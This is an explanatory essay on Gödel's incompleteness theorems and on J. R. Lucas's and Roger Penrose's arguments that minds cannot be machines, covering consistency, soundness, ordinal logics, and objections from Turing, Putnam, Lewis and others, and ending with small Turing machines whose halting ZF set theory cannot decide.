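# Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds are not machines: a precedent for overreading theorems about AI

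## What do Gödel's incompleteness theorems say?

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems about what a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules can prove about whole numbers. The theorems entered debates about machines because such a system amounts to a computer program that prints theorems, and a person outside the system seems able to recognise as true a sentence that the program will never print.

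In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorems to argue that no machine can match the human mind. Most logicians and philosophers think the argument fails, and the dispute is largely about the conditions under which the theorems hold.

### Formal systems and machines

A formal system consists of an exactly specified language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules, so that checking a proof requires no judgement. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has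 it. Induction provides a separate axiom for every property the language can express, but checking whether a sentence is one of these axioms is routine. Below, "F proves A" means only that a proof of A exists in the system F, and "F refutes A" means that F proves the negation of A.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Consistency and completeness concern only which strings of symbols can be derived from which, whereas soundness depends on what the symbols mean. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, because elementary logic lets one derive any statement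 from a contradiction.

Formal systems are interchangeable with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited time and memory. To turn a formal system F into a machine, one can write a program that goes through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof in F, and prints the last line of each proof. The program eventually prints every theorem of F and nothing else.

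Conversely, a machine's output can be turned into a formal system. The printed sentences themselves may not work as axioms, because a formal system needs a mechanical test for its axioms and there may be no way to tell that the machine will *never* print a certain sentence. Instead, we can replace the n-th printed sentence A with "A and A and … and A", where A appears n times. To test whether a candidate is an axiom, we count the repetitions, run the machine up to its n-th output and compare. The resulting system proves exactly what follows logically from the machine's output. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, treats this correspondence between formal systems and Turing machines as a basic theorem and an uncontroversial part of the debate, and the later arguments about minds switch freely between the two.

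A program that lists F's theorems will eventually list every one, but if a sentence has not yet appeared, we can't tell from the list whether it ever will. If F were consistent and complete, waiting would always settle whether a sentence A is a theorem, because either A or its negation would eventually appear. But no mechanical method can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent system with enough arithmetic, so such a system cannot be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls this difference between listing a set and deciding it the essence, at a very abstract level, of the first theorem. Gödel's own proof also produces a particular sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove, and the argument about minds needs that sentence.

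### Building the Gödel sentence

The construction begins with a code that turns symbols into numbers. Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, gave the symbol 0 the number 1, the symbol f ("the successor of") the number 3, negation the number 5, and so on. A string of symbols with the numbers n₁, n₂, n₃ … has the code 2^n₁ × 3^n₂ × 5^n₃ …, with one prime for each place in the string. For example, Gödel's notation writes the numeral for two as ff0, and its code is 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so one can recover the string from its code mechanically. A proof is a finite series of formulas, and the same method gives it a code.

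Under this coding, "x is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code y" is a relation between two numbers, as definite as "x is divisible by y". Gödel defined it through a chain of 45 definitions that starts from divisibility. The arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) expresses this relation. A mechanical check can determine whether the relation holds for any two particular numbers, and F contains enough arithmetic to prove the corresponding instance of Prf when it holds and refute that instance when it does not.

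Let Prov(y) be the formula "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)", which means that the sentence with code y has a proof in F. If F proves A, then F proves Prov(a), where a is the code of A. But if F does not prove A, F does not necessarily prove the negation of Prov(a), because no finite number of checks can rule out proofs of every length.

The last step produces the sentence itself. List all formulas of F that have one free variable, R(1), R(2), R(3) and so on. For each n, insert the number n into the formula R(n), and ask whether F proves the result. "F does not prove the result of inserting n into R(n)" is, thanks to the code, an arithmetical condition on n. It has one free variable, so it stands somewhere in the list, say at place q. Now insert q into R(q). The sentence that comes out holds exactly if F does not prove the result of inserting q into R(q), and that result is the very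 sentence in question. Call it G, or G(F) where the system matters, and let g be its code. In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "if and only if":

F proves: G ↔ ¬Prov(g)

Gödel described G as a proposition that "asserts its own unprovability", and he added that this is not circular, because G refers to whichever formula is at a certain place in a list, and it only turns out afterwards that this formula is G itself. The Stanford entry cautions against taking the self-reference too literally. The proof uses only the fact that F proves that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, which is much weaker than their having the same meaning.

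### What F cannot do with G

Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, so F proves Prov(g). By the equivalence, F also proves ¬Prov(g), so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. The argument uses no other assumption about F.

Showing that F does not refute G requires more than the consistency of F. Suppose F proves ¬G. By the equivalence, F then proves Prov(g), which says that some number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, there is no such proof, and F proves of each particular number that it does not code one. F therefore proves that such a number exists while ruling out every candidate. This is very odd for a theory of the whole numbers, but it is not a contradiction, because no finite proof can combine the infinitely many denials to refute the existence claim.

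To exclude the odd case, we have to assume that F proves no false claims of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a property", where a mechanical check can settle whether any given number has the property. Logicians call this 1-consistency or Σ₁-soundness. Gödel assumed a somewhat stronger condition, ω-consistency, which forbids the same pattern for properties of any complexity. Both conditions are stronger than consistency.

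In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for the extra assumption by using a different sentence, R. In F, R is equivalent to the statement that for every proof of R in F, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. Suppose F is consistent. If F proves R, by a proof with code n, then ¬R has no proof, and F can verify that no number below n codes one. F therefore proves that R has a proof with code n and that ¬R has no proof with a smaller code. This implies ¬R, so F also proves ¬R, which contradicts its consistency. If F instead proves ¬R, by a proof with code m, then R has no proof, and F can verify that no number up to m codes one. F therefore proves that any proof of R must have a larger code than this proof of ¬R. This implies R, so F also proves R, which is again a contradiction. So if F is consistent, it proves neither R nor ¬R.

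G is true if F is consistent. G is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G in F, and the first half of the argument showed that no number does if F is consistent. The equivalence follows from a few true axioms about addition and multiplication, so it holds even if F also proves falsehoods. If F is inconsistent, it proves everything, including G, so G is false. The usual label for G, "true but unprovable", therefore leaves out two qualifications: G is unprovable *in F*, and it is true *if F is consistent*.

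### The two theorems with their hypotheses

The first incompleteness theorem, with Rosser's improvement, concerns any formal system F that contains a small amount of arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, known as Q, is enough: it has seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, and no induction. F need not be a theory of numbers on its face, so long as one can translate the axioms of Q into its language and prove them there, as one can in set theory. For every such F:

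- If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F).
- If F also proves no false simple existence claims, F does not refute G(F).
- If F is consistent, F neither proves nor refutes its Rosser sentence.

Each of the theorem's hypotheses is needed. The theorem does not cover everything that mathematicians axiomatise. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and so are the standard theory of the real numbers and elementary Euclidean geometry. The theorem also requires a mechanical test for axioms. The set of *all* true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program lists it. Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom does not make the system complete, because the result is a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

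The second theorem concerns the consistency of a formal system F, expressed by Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1. If F is consistent and has somewhat more arithmetic than Q (PA has more than enough), then F does not prove Con(F). If F also proves no false simple existence claims, it does not refute Con(F) either.

The second theorem also assumes that the formula for provability used in Con(F) behaves like provability inside F. If F proves a sentence, it must also prove that the sentence is provable, and it must be able to prove this general fact about itself. F must also prove that whatever follows by modus ponens from provable sentences is provable. Rosser's modified notion of proof, which counts a proof only if no smaller proof of the negation exists, does not meet these conditions, and F can prove a "consistency" sentence built from it. These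 differences in how provability is expressed do not matter for the first theorem.

Gödel proved the first theorem for one system, a variant of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and remarked that the method applied to a wide class of others. Zach notes in a guide to Gödel's paper, *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, that Gödel only sketched the proof of the second theorem and never wrote the sequel he announced; David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939. The first theorem could not be stated in full generality until the mid-1930s, when Alan Turing and others defined mechanical procedures and so gave "any formal system" an exact meaning.

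### The conditional that F does prove

Gödel's route to the second theorem is also the most useful part of the story for what comes later. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G is elementary. It deals with finite strings and their codes, and F, given the little extra arithmetic, can carry it out. So F proves the arithmetical version of the statement "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G", and since F also proves the right-hand side equivalent to G, the upshot is:

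F proves: if Con(F), then G(F)

F proves that Con(F) implies G(F), so if it also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F). A consistent F does not prove G(F), so it does not prove Con(F) either. F also proves the converse, that G(F) implies Con(F), because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, and a system that does not prove G(F) must therefore be consistent. F thus proves that G(F) and Con(F) are equivalent.

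A person who works through Gödel's proof from outside F reaches the same conditional, that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A machine that lists the theorems of F also prints this conditional, but if F is consistent, the machine never prints the statement that F is consistent. Anyone who wants to assert G(F) outright needs separate grounds for believing that F is consistent, because the theorem does not provide them.

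The second theorem rules out a proof of Con(F) within F, but other methods can sometimes prove that F is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond what PA can prove. Second-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of numbers, also proves Con(PA). But these proofs rest on principles that PA lacks, and a person who doubted PA would hardly find second-order arithmetic more secure.

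### A consistent system that proves a falsehood

A concrete example helps distinguish consistency from soundness. The theory T consists of PA plus one axiom, the negation of Con(PA), or informally, "PA is inconsistent".

If PA is consistent, so is T. If T, which is PA together with ¬Con(PA), proved a contradiction, then PA on its own would prove Con(PA), and the second theorem rules that out for a consistent PA.

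Yet if PA is consistent, T's new axiom is false, so T proves a falsehood in one line. T proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For each particular number, T also proves that this number codes no such proof. T is therefore an example of a consistent system in the odd state described above.

Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, so from "PA is inconsistent" T derives "T is inconsistent", or ¬Con(T). Since T also proves that G(T) and Con(T) are equivalent, it proves ¬G(T). But T is consistent, given that PA is, so G(T) is true and T refutes its own true Gödel sentence. This does not contradict the first theorem, which implies only that a consistent system does not prove its Gödel sentence. To guarantee that the system does not refute it either, the theorem requires soundness for simple existence claims, which T lacks. Because T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes its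 Rosser sentence.

A machine that listed the theorems of T would eventually print a sentence expressing that T is inconsistent, but it would never print a contradiction, so watching for contradictions would not expose the error. Checking for consistency also can't tell us whether to accept T or its opposite, PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. If PA is sound, both theories are consistent, but only the second is sound. So an argument that requires a machine or a mathematician to be right about arithmetic needs a stronger premise than consistency.

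### What the theorems leave out

The first theorem shows that each suitable system leaves some truth unproved. It is often taken to show that there is a truth no system can prove, but that does not follow. Any sentence that F leaves open is trivially provable in another system, namely F with that sentence as an axiom, and often there is also a natural system that proves it. Gödel wrote that his own undecidable sentences are "not at all absolutely undecidable", because one can pass to a higher system that settles them. Koellner gives a series of examples: second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic but not its own, and so on up through set theory.

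A weaker, related statement is true. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is enough for all ordinary mathematics, but if it is consistent, there are arithmetical truths that it does not prove. To prove them, mathematicians would need principles that they do not currently regard as unproblematic. This limit applies to the methods now in common use, and people might accept further principles later.

The theorems are about formal systems, not minds. In his introduction to the English translation of Gödel's paper, R. B. Braithwaite insisted that, strictly speaking, they concern a calculus of symbols that has not yet been interpreted as being about numbers. The theorems alone do not settle whether a person's mathematical reasoning corresponds to some formal system, whether it is consistent, or whether the person could recognise a description of it. Gödel thought his theorems were relevant to these questions,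 but his conclusion about minds was an either-or statement.

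## How did Lucas get from the theorem to a claim about minds?

The American logician Emil Post drew a conclusion about minds from incompleteness before Lucas did. In 1941 he wrote that no machine would ever give a complete logic, because "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, reports that Post claimed to have had the thought as early as 1924. But a few pages later in the 1941 text, Post rejected the inference that man is not a machine. He wrote that it follows only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can.

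Alan Turing discussed the idea as an objection to his own view that machines could be intelligent, and called it the "mathematical objection". Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* quotes Turing's version from a 1948 report. According to that version, if we use a machine to determine which mathematical statements are true and tolerate no wrong results, it will give no answer to some questions, whereas human intelligence seems able to find ever more powerful methods.

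The condition about wrong results matters because the theorems rule out a machine that answers every arithmetical question and never errs, but not one that answers every question and is sometimes wrong. People are sometimes wrong too. Turing had said in a lecture of February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", a remark excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*.

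Turing (1950) gave his fullest reply in his article on whether machines can think. He used his own theorem about machines instead of Gödel's. The questioner describes some machine and asks, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If the described machine is related in a certain simple way to the machine being questioned, the machine being questioned answers wrongly or never answers. Turing replied that logicians had proved limits for any particular machine, but people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when they catch a machine out, and that they have then beaten only one machine, while another may well answer the same question correctly.

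According to *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* (2003), Turing believed that human mathematicians can keep inventing new rules and methods of proof, with no upper bound on what they can prove. But he expected something similar of machines. In 1950 he wrote that they could observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs.

Ernest Nagel and James Newman brought the conclusion against machines to a wide public in 1958 with their book *Gödel's Proof*. They wrote that the brain appears to embody rules of operation far more powerful than those of "currently conceived" machines. Krajewski notes that "currently conceived" leaves room for machines of some new kind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called their conclusion a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam had dogmatically assumed that a machine equivalent to the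 mind could reproduce every conceivable proof of its own consistency. Gödel's theorem cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether people have methods of proof that no machine has.

### Lucas's premises

J. R. Lucas read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it two years later. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, said that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts but wanted to see the whole argument set out before committing himself. Split into its parts, it looks like this:

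1. A machine has a definite, finite stock of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, and it works by applying them. (Definition)
2. There is a formal system F whose theorems are the arithmetical sentences that the machine can produce as true, along with whatever follows logically from them. (Theorem, given the definition)
3. A machine that models the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because people can. (Assumption)
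4. A machine that models the mind must be consistent. (Assumption)
5. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, F does not prove G(F), so the machine never produces G(F) as true. (Theorem)
6. If F is consistent, G(F) is true. (Theorem)
7. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true. (Assumption)
8. That person can therefore do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. (Follows from the lines above)
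9. A person can do the same to any other machine that anyone proposes. (Assumption)
10. No machine is an adequate model of the mind. (Follows)

Critics have objected most to the assumption that a person can see that G(F) is true, because the theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent.

The requirement about arithmetic is fairly safe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that people joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves rather than sit around uttering theorems. Lucas answered that many people can still recognise basic arithmetical truths when asked, so a machine that couldn't would be a poor copy of a person, whatever else it could do.

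Lucas's definition of a machine includes one that chooses at random among permitted steps. His argument still applies to such a machine, because F describes everything it could produce. He also allows that a very complex artefact might stop being predictable from its parts and might get the Gödel question right. He would then say that its builder had created a mind, and that the artefact was no longer a machine in the relevant sense. So the argument sets no limit on what engineers can build, and Krajewski objects that at this point the dispute becomes partly a disagreement about words.

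The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a harder case for the definition, a machine that guesses. It adds unproved statements to its axioms, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out in reply that the machine might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which would leave it consistent but wrong about arithmetic, like the theory T described above. He also claimed that if the machine picks its axioms by a rule, one can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other system.

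The warning about false axioms is right, but the claim about rules is too quick. Gödel's theorem applies to a set of sentences only if a program can list them. A guessing machine can drop a sentence it has accepted, and nothing in its output marks an acceptance as final, so there may be no program that lists the sentences it keeps for good. If PA is consistent, some of these machines settle, in the long run, on a theory that is both consistent and complete. Because that theory must contain falsehoods, the machine eventually answers every question but gets some wrong, which illustrates Turing's point about fallibility.

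### One machine at a time

Lucas accepted Turing's remark that a person triumphs over one machine at a time, but he thought it was beside the point. Mechanism is the claim that some single machine can do everything a mind can do. To refute it, one only has to find a difference between the mind and each proposed machine, and the difference can vary from machine to machine. Lucas compared this to a game in which the mechanist moves first by producing a definite machine. Lucas then points to something he can do and the machine cannot, and the mechanist may revise the machine and try again.

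The game is logically coherent, because a person could outdo each machine without outdoing all of them at once, just as every number has a larger one although no number is larger than all the others. But refuting mechanism requires showing that the person will win every round, and winning every round so far does not show that.

Lucas later described this gap openly. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), the text of a talk he gave in 1990, he said he was offering "a schema for constructing a disproof" of each mechanist theory, rather than a single knock-down proof. He divided the argument into a "hard negative argument" against a particular machine and a "hand-waving positive argument" that something similar will work against the next one. In *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003), a talk from 1996, he added that the schema needs adapting to each case and relies on the mind's ability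 to improvise.

Gödel's theorem lets a person see the truth of a sentence that a particular machine cannot prove, provided that the person knows the machine is consistent. To extend this to all machines, Lucas relies on confidence that people will always be able to adapt, which the theorem does not support because it is not about people. His game also requires the mechanist to name a machine, but the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that a person might be a machine without anyone knowing which one.

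### Penrose and the halting problem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He used Turing's theorem on the halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Penrose considered the collective activity of the world's mathematicians, whereas Lucas had considered individuals who can follow Gödel's proof.

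The argument from halting starts with a list of all programs that take one number as input: C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Suppose that A is a program meant to capture every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers q and n, A stops only if it has established that C_q runs forever on input n. Suppose also that A is sound, so that if it stops, C_q does run forever on input n.

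Now we give A the same number twice. With input (n, n), A depends only on n, so it is itself a program on the list, say C_k. Then A with input (k, k) and C_k with input k are the same computation. If this computation stopped, A would have established that C_k runs forever on input k. Since A is sound, the computation would then run forever, which is a contradiction. So the computation does run forever. We have just established this, but A never will, because it would have to stop to do so. It seems to follow that A does not capture all of the mathematicians' methods.

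Lucas explained in 1990 that he had preferred Gödel's theorem to Turing's because Gödel's yields a truth that we can recognise, whereas Turing's shows only that a computer cannot do something, which doesn't make it obvious that a mind could. He overdrew the contrast, because the reasoning about A also ends in a particular truth. It also has the same weak point, since only someone who knows that A is sound is entitled to draw the conclusion. Krajewski treats the two routes as basically equivalent, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Penrose's 1989 version faces many of the same objections as Lucas's. Penrose gave a substantially different argument in 1994.

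### Adding the missing sentence

The obvious reply to both men is to add the missing sentence to the machine. Let F₀ be PA, and let F₁ be F₀ with Con(F₀) as an extra axiom. F₀ proves that Con(F₀) and G(F₀) are equivalent, so F₁ proves G(F₀). But F₁ is also a formal system, and if it is consistent, it does not prove G(F₁). Adding Con(F₁) gives F₂, which proves G(F₁) but not G(F₂), and so on. If PA is sound, every system in the series is sound, because each step adds a true sentence.

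A mechanist can also build the entire series into one machine. Writing down Con(Fₙ) for each number n is routine, so a program can do it. Lucas considered a machine with such a "Goedelizing operator" in 1961. This machine's theorems are those of F_ω, the union of all the Fₙ, where ω denotes the first position after all the finite ones.

F_ω is consistent if every Fₙ is, because a proof of a contradiction in F_ω would use only finitely many axioms and so would already be a proof in some Fₙ. F_ω is also a formal system whose axioms a program can recognise, so it does not prove Con(F_ω). It proves "F₀ is consistent", "F₁ is consistent" and so on, but not the general statement that every Fₙ is consistent. A person who understands the construction can assert that statement. Adding it gives the system at stage ω + 1, and the series continues through ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on to a second union at stage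 ω·2.

To say how far this can go, we need ordinals, which measure the lengths of well-orderings. An ordering is a well-ordering if every non-empty collection of its members has a first member, so you can't keep stepping back to earlier members forever. For example, putting all the even whole numbers before all the odd ones (0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …) gives a well-ordering of length ω·2. The whole numbers including the negative ones, in their usual order, are not well-ordered, because you can count down from 0 forever.

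An ordinal is *computable* if some well-ordering of whole numbers has that length and a program can decide which numbers belong to it and which of any two comes first. For example, ω·2 is computable because the program only has to check which numbers are even and then compare sizes. The series of systems can use only computable ordinals, because the system at a given stage is a formal system only if a program can recognise its axioms, and to do that the program needs instructions it can follow for running through the earlier stages.

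### Why no program names all the stages

A mechanist cannot end the game by building in every computable ordinal at once, because any program that lists only descriptions of computable well-orderings leaves out some length. We can place all the listed orderings end to end, in the order in which the program lists them, and add one more item after them all. The result is a well-ordering, and it is computable because a program can decide which of two items comes first. It is longer than every ordering on the list, so its length is missing from the list.

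In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter used a theorem of this kind by the logicians Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene against Lucas. From time to time the game requires a new way of naming ordinals, and no rule supplies all the names, so a person may also run out of them. Lucas replied that Hofstadter was assuming that the mind has the limits of a machine, which is the point in dispute. He also said that naming these ordinals is the mechanist's problem, since the mind only has to go one step beyond whatever machine the mechanist proposes, which is always easy.

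The limit on programs does not by itself imply a limit on people. But Lucas needs to show that people lack the limit, and he can't do that by pointing out that Hofstadter hasn't proved they have it.

A bigger problem with the claim that the next step is easy is that a program can also go easily from a system to its consistency statement. The hard part comes earlier, when the person has to judge whether the system is sound. Suppose that the mechanist's machine relies on a long and complicated description of an ordering. If the description gives a well-ordering, and PA is sound, then so is the machine's system. If the ordering allows an endless descent, the system's soundness is no longer guaranteed. No program can list exactly the correct descriptions, so no program can sort all the correct ones from the incorrect ones. A person who could always tell them apart would therefore have an ability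 that no machine has, and anyone using that ability in the argument would first have to establish that people have it.

Turing was well aware of this judgement. In a 1939 paper on ordinal logics, he wrote that recognising a formula as a description of an ordinal takes intuition. He thought a proof should show clearly where it relies on intuition and should strain it as little as possible. Lucas cites this in support of his own view, but concedes that Turing did not conclude that mechanism is false.

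The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Judson Webb turned the difficulty into a dilemma. If Lucas has a reliable method for outdoing any machine, someone can program a machine to use it. If he has no such method, it is unclear how he knows he will always succeed. Lucas replied that when the standard names for ordinals run out, people invent new ones through ingenuity rather than by following a rule, and that someone can have "got the hang" of a way of arguing without being able to write it down as a program. He admitted he could not prove this to a determined mechanist. He may still be right, but a mechanist has no more reason to accept that human ingenuity exceeds every program than to accept Lucas's conclusion.

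### Turing's completeness theorem

The 1939 paper also contains a theorem that seems at first to support Lucas. It concerns sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a mechanical check can settle whether any given number has P. Goldbach's conjecture and all consistency statements have this form. Turing proved that every true sentence of this form has a proof at stage ω + 1 of the series, provided one picks a suitable description of that stage.

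The proof depends on how we describe the stages below ω. For Goldbach's conjecture, we write a program that checks all even numbers up to n before it supplies stage n. If they all pass, it supplies the ordinary system Fₙ. If one fails, it instead supplies the system at the stage we are building, which consists of U, the union of the stages below ω, plus the axiom Con(U). This is circular, but there are standard methods for writing programs that refer to themselves.

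Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then U includes the axiom Con(U), so U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so PA proves that if U is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true. At the next stage Con(U) is an axiom, and Goldbach's conjecture follows in one step.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the check never fails, U has the same theorems as F_ω, and the description of stage ω + 1 is correct. If the conjecture is false, the description is wrong and the system is inconsistent. So we would have to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true before we could trust this short proof. The theorem guarantees that a correct description exists for every truth of this form, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise that description.

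The theorem also leaves out many arithmetical truths. Even if we added every true sentence of this form to PA, we still couldn't prove some more complex truths. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that we can prove all the truths of arithmetic by adding principles stronger than consistency at each stage, but this again depends on choosing the right descriptions.

### Lewis's objection

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis coined the term "Lucas arithmetic" for what Lucas would produce if he could keep recognising Gödel sentences without limit. Lewis accepted that no Turing machine can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, and that someone who could would not be a machine. But he saw no reason to think that Lucas, or anyone else, can tell in general which sentences belong to it.

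Turing's theorem implies that if Lucas arithmetic contains everything provable at any correctly described stage, it contains every true sentence of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who could recognise all of its sentences could settle every open question of that form by waiting for either the sentence or a counterexample to appear, and no mathematician can do anything like that.

Lucas replied in 1970 that he did not need the whole of Lucas arithmetic. To show that he is not a particular machine, he has to produce only "a small, relevant part" of it, and one sentence that the machine cannot prove is enough. This is right for a single machine, provided that he can know the sentence is true.

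This is not enough to rule out all machines. After any number of rounds, Lucas has produced a finite list of sentences, and some machine can print that list along with every theorem of PA. Lucas answered this sort of point by saying that what matters is what a living person could still go on to do, not what he has done so far. But if some machine can list every arithmetical sentence that an idealised Lucas could ever come to recognise as true, then he can never produce one that the machine lacks. So when Lucas says that he can find a missing sentence for every machine, he is saying that no machine can list everything he could come to recognise as true, which is what he set out to prove.

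## Can people see that a Gödel sentence is true?

Hilary Putnam published what became the standard reply to Lucas in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper. Suppose someone proposes a machine as a model of a mathematician, and F is the machine's formal system. Gödel's proof shows her only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To show something the machine can't prove, she has to establish that F is consistent, and Putnam thought she was unlikely to manage that if F was very complicated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had already raised the objection with Lucas in conversation, and Lucas discusses it in the 1961 paper.

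Computer programs have since checked Gödel's proof line by line. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used the Boyer–Moore theorem prover to verify the first theorem, in Rosser's version, for a theory of finite sets. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson verified both theorems using the program Isabelle, again for a theory of finite sets. The second theorem matters more here because its proof requires deriving the conditional inside the system itself, a step that Paulson's check covers. People supplied the ideas in both cases, so these proofs are no evidence that a program would have thought of Gödel's construction. But Lucas's argument is about which sentences a machine can produce as true, and a machine can produce the conditional.

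A machine can even prove the Gödel sentence of the theory of finite sets without assuming that the theory is consistent. Isabelle's higher-order logic is much stronger than this theory and proves it consistent, so a program that lists the theorems of higher-order logic will eventually print the weaker theory's Gödel sentence. A person reaches the same conclusion in the same way, by relying on a stronger theory that she trusts.

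### What Lucas would have to recognise

Lucas claimed that for "any machine which is consistent" and can do simple arithmetic, people can see the truth of a sentence that the machine can't produce. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, points out that this wording requires only that the machine be consistent, whether or not anyone knows it. For the claim to hold, people would have to be able to recognise every such machine as consistent.

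It can be hard to tell whether a system is consistent. Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture to Robinson arithmetic (Q), a weak system with seven axioms. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Q can verify this by calculation, so Q plus the conjecture is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, Q plus the conjecture has only true axioms, so it is consistent. Anyone who could tell whether this system is consistent could therefore tell whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The same holds for every other statement whose counterexamples Q can verify by calculation. Lucas told Lewis that he needs only one sentence to beat one machine, but for the machine that corresponds to this system, seeing that the sentence is true is as hard as seeing that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

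Raatikainen says that a general ability of this kind would amount to an oracle, Turing's word for an imaginary device that always answers some class of questions correctly even though no program can. He sees no reason to believe that people have such powers.

Lucas can't avoid the problem by asserting the Gödel sentence of every system he meets. Some of those systems will be inconsistent, and the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent system is false. It can also be refuted in PA, because the inconsistent system proves it and that proof can be checked in PA. So if Lucas accepts PA as well, he contradicts himself. Krajewski gives a general theorem to this effect and concludes that every argument in Lucas's style leads to either a vicious circle or a contradiction.

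Raatikainen suspects that textbooks have misled people here, because they usually introduce Gödel's theorem with a weak and familiar system. Almost nobody doubts that Q is consistent, and most people are nearly as sure about PA. Reasonable people may have a lingering doubt about second-order arithmetic and more doubts about set theory. Set theorists also study much stronger axioms, which assert that enormous infinite sets exist. For some of these, the only evidence of consistency may be that they seem to describe a coherent idea, avoid the known paradoxes and have not led to a contradiction so far. A person's confidence in G(F) can't reasonably exceed their confidence in F's consistency, so it must also vary from system to system, but Lucas's argument requires G(F) to be as certain as 2 + 2 = 4 for every system.

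### A machine with 215 states

Set theory provides a concrete test. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes a Turing machine that goes through all possible proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1, so it halts if and only if ZF contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this, because that would prove ZF's own consistency. Adding the axiom of choice, which turns ZF into ZFC, makes no difference, because if ZFC proves that a machine never halts, so does ZF.

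Researchers have competed to make such machines small, usually measured by the number of states. Each state determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, depending on the symbol it reads on its tape. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records. Adam Yedidia and Aaronson started in May 2016 with 7,910 states, relying on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states the same month with a different machine, and by August 2025 Andrew Wade had reached 432. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026. The current one, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states and comes with a file for the proof checker Rocq.

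The machine has 215 states and two tape symbols, so its table has 430 instructions and would fit on a few sheets of paper. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. Could a person see that it never halts?

Studying the table is unlikely to help. The 2025 paper *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* settles the behaviour of five-state machines, but it names six-state machines that are good candidates for open mathematical problems. There is a 15-state machine that halts only if a conjecture by Paul Erdős is false, and a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Running the 215-state machine is not much use either, because if it ever halts, it may take far too many steps for anyone to simulate.

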